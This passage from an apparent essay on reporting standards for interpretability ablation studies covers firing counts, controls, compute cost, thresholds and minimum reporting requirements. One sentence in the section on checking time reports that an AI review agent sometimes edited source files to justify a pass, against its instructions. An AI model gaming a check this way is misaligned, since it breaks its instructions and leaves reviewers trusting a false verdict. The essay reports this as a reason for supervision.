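| Firing inputs | Reading "never active" as "no effect" | Bal; statistics |
| Both averages and their intervals | Confusing the effect of an active feature with its effect across all dates; treating a chance difference as real | Statistics |
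| Controls | Crediting the feature with damage that any similar edit would do | Lan and colleagues; statistics |
| Layer profile and choice | Taking the largest of several noisy effects at face value | Statistics |
| Other choices | Treating one set-up as the only reasonable one | Noël; Méloux and colleagues |
| Seeds and code | Assuming that the text describes everything the program did | Bai and colleagues; Bal |

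The position in this example depends on the text, not the dictionary, so a researcher with another dictionary can measure at the same tokens. Defining positions by the text is easy for dates but harder for a feature without an obvious trigger. For such a feature, the report could include a list of randomly chosen tokens where it is active.

The number of inputs on which a unit fires matters most when the measured effect is zero. Even in Bal's well-trained dictionary, two of the 22 recovered features were matched nearly perfectly by units (cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998) that never fired in 500 samples with the known feature present, so ablating them had exactly zero effect. That result shows only that the units don't fire for those features, whereas a zero from a unit that fires on every sample would show that removing it changes nothing.

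Neither Noël's four items nor Méloux and colleagues' recommendations specifically cover how the researchers chose the layer. In the example, the effect at layer 12 was 0.33 on the articles used to choose the layer and 0.31 on the new ones, so the main result is 0.31. Layers 11 to 14 have similar effects in the profile, so the report should not claim that layer 12 is special.

All three results under "Other choices" lie below the main interval of 0.28 to 0.34. The interval covers only the random choice of news articles, so these results don't contradict it. Someone who plans to use another dictionary, or to work with contracts, should expect an effect of perhaps 0.2 to 0.3 nats, and the narrow interval alone would mislead them.

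### Is this too much to ask?

The example takes about 32,000 runs of the model, nearly 20,000 of them for the 99 controls. For comparison, measuring the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small takes about 65,000 runs for a single prompt. Using 19 controls instead of 99 reduces the total to about 16,000 but raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.01 to 0.05. Even 32,000 runs is manageable for one feature, but at that rate a whole dictionary of 16,384 features would take more than 500 million. Researchers can screen the dictionary with a method that takes less compute and write full reports for the few features that their conclusions depend on.

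Bootstrap resampling takes almost no extra compute if the researchers have saved the effect on every input, because they can resample the saved numbers without running the model again. Publishing those numbers also lets readers try a different average or interval. Bootstrapping takes more work when the analysis includes a fitting step, such as training a dictionary, because the researchers would have to repeat that step for each resample.

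The time needed to check a report also matters. Bai and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours per project, and often more than 3.35 hours on human-written repositories. Their AI agent took under half an hour for most AI-generated projects and about an hour for the others. That makes routine checks more realistic, but someone has to supervise the agent, because in early runs it sometimes changed the source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this.

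A stronger objection is that the thresholds are arbitrary. No theory gives 0.8 as the right overlap for a circuit, and Méloux and colleagues present it only as a suggestion for discussion. A circuit with an overlap of 0.79 is hardly less stable than one with 0.81. Bal's differing Linux and Windows counts also show how a threshold can turn an invisible rounding difference into a different result. Reports should therefore give the measured value, so readers can apply their own threshold. A fixed threshold is still useful when researchers set it before they see the data, because they can't then move it to suit the result.

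People can also follow a checklist without thinking. Lan and colleagues warn that passing one can give a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to state minimum requirements and leave the rest flexible. Bai and colleagues found that yes-or-no items work badly when the evidence is mixed. Someone could accurately complete every row of the example for a feature whose label is wrong. The entries would still make the mistake easier to find, because another researcher could look at the texts on which the feature fires.

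Strict rules could also slow down early work. A researcher searching hundreds of features for something interesting does not need 99 controls for each. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from free exploration, although they think interpretability research now has enough experience to start setting standards. The requirements should be less strict for reports that make weaker claims.

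### A minimum for each kind of claim

An exploratory claim says that a feature looks worth studying further. A few sentences are enough to report it, provided they include:

- the model, the dictionary and the hook point;
- the removal formula, baseline, position and readout;
- the source of the inputs, how many there were, and on how many the feature fired;
- the average effect and its spread across inputs;
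- how many features, layers and readouts the researchers tried before settling on this result.

The last item is easy to leave out because papers rarely report failed attempts. Without it, readers can't tell whether an effect of 0.2 logits was the first thing the researchers measured or the largest of 400. An exploratory report can omit controls and a p-value, but then it should not claim that the model relies on the feature.

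A confirmatory claim says that a feature has a particular effect, or a larger one than comparable features. It needs everything in the exploratory list, plus:

- a feature, layer, position, readout and decision rule fixed before the final measurement;
- new inputs, in numbers that the researchers chose from a pilot or a stated target for precision;
- an interval that treats tokens from the same text as related;
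- controls with edits of similar size, measured at comparable positions;
- at least one result under another defensible choice, preferably the one most likely to change the conclusion;
- the assumptions behind the causal claim, with a test of at least one;
- code that produces the published numbers, and the effect on every input.

Researchers who compare dictionaries should measure them at the same tokens. Those who make a claim about a ranking or a circuit should also report how often its members change under resampling.

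*Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) meets the first requirement very thoroughly. Before the data existed, it archived a machine-checkable criterion for every quantitative claim, along with checksums for the scripts. The archive also records a failed test and problems during the runs. Noël kept a simpler log. He wrote down predictions and decision rules before running experiments where possible, and marked the entries he reconstructed later. For most ablation studies, a dated file like this would be enough to show which choices came before the results.
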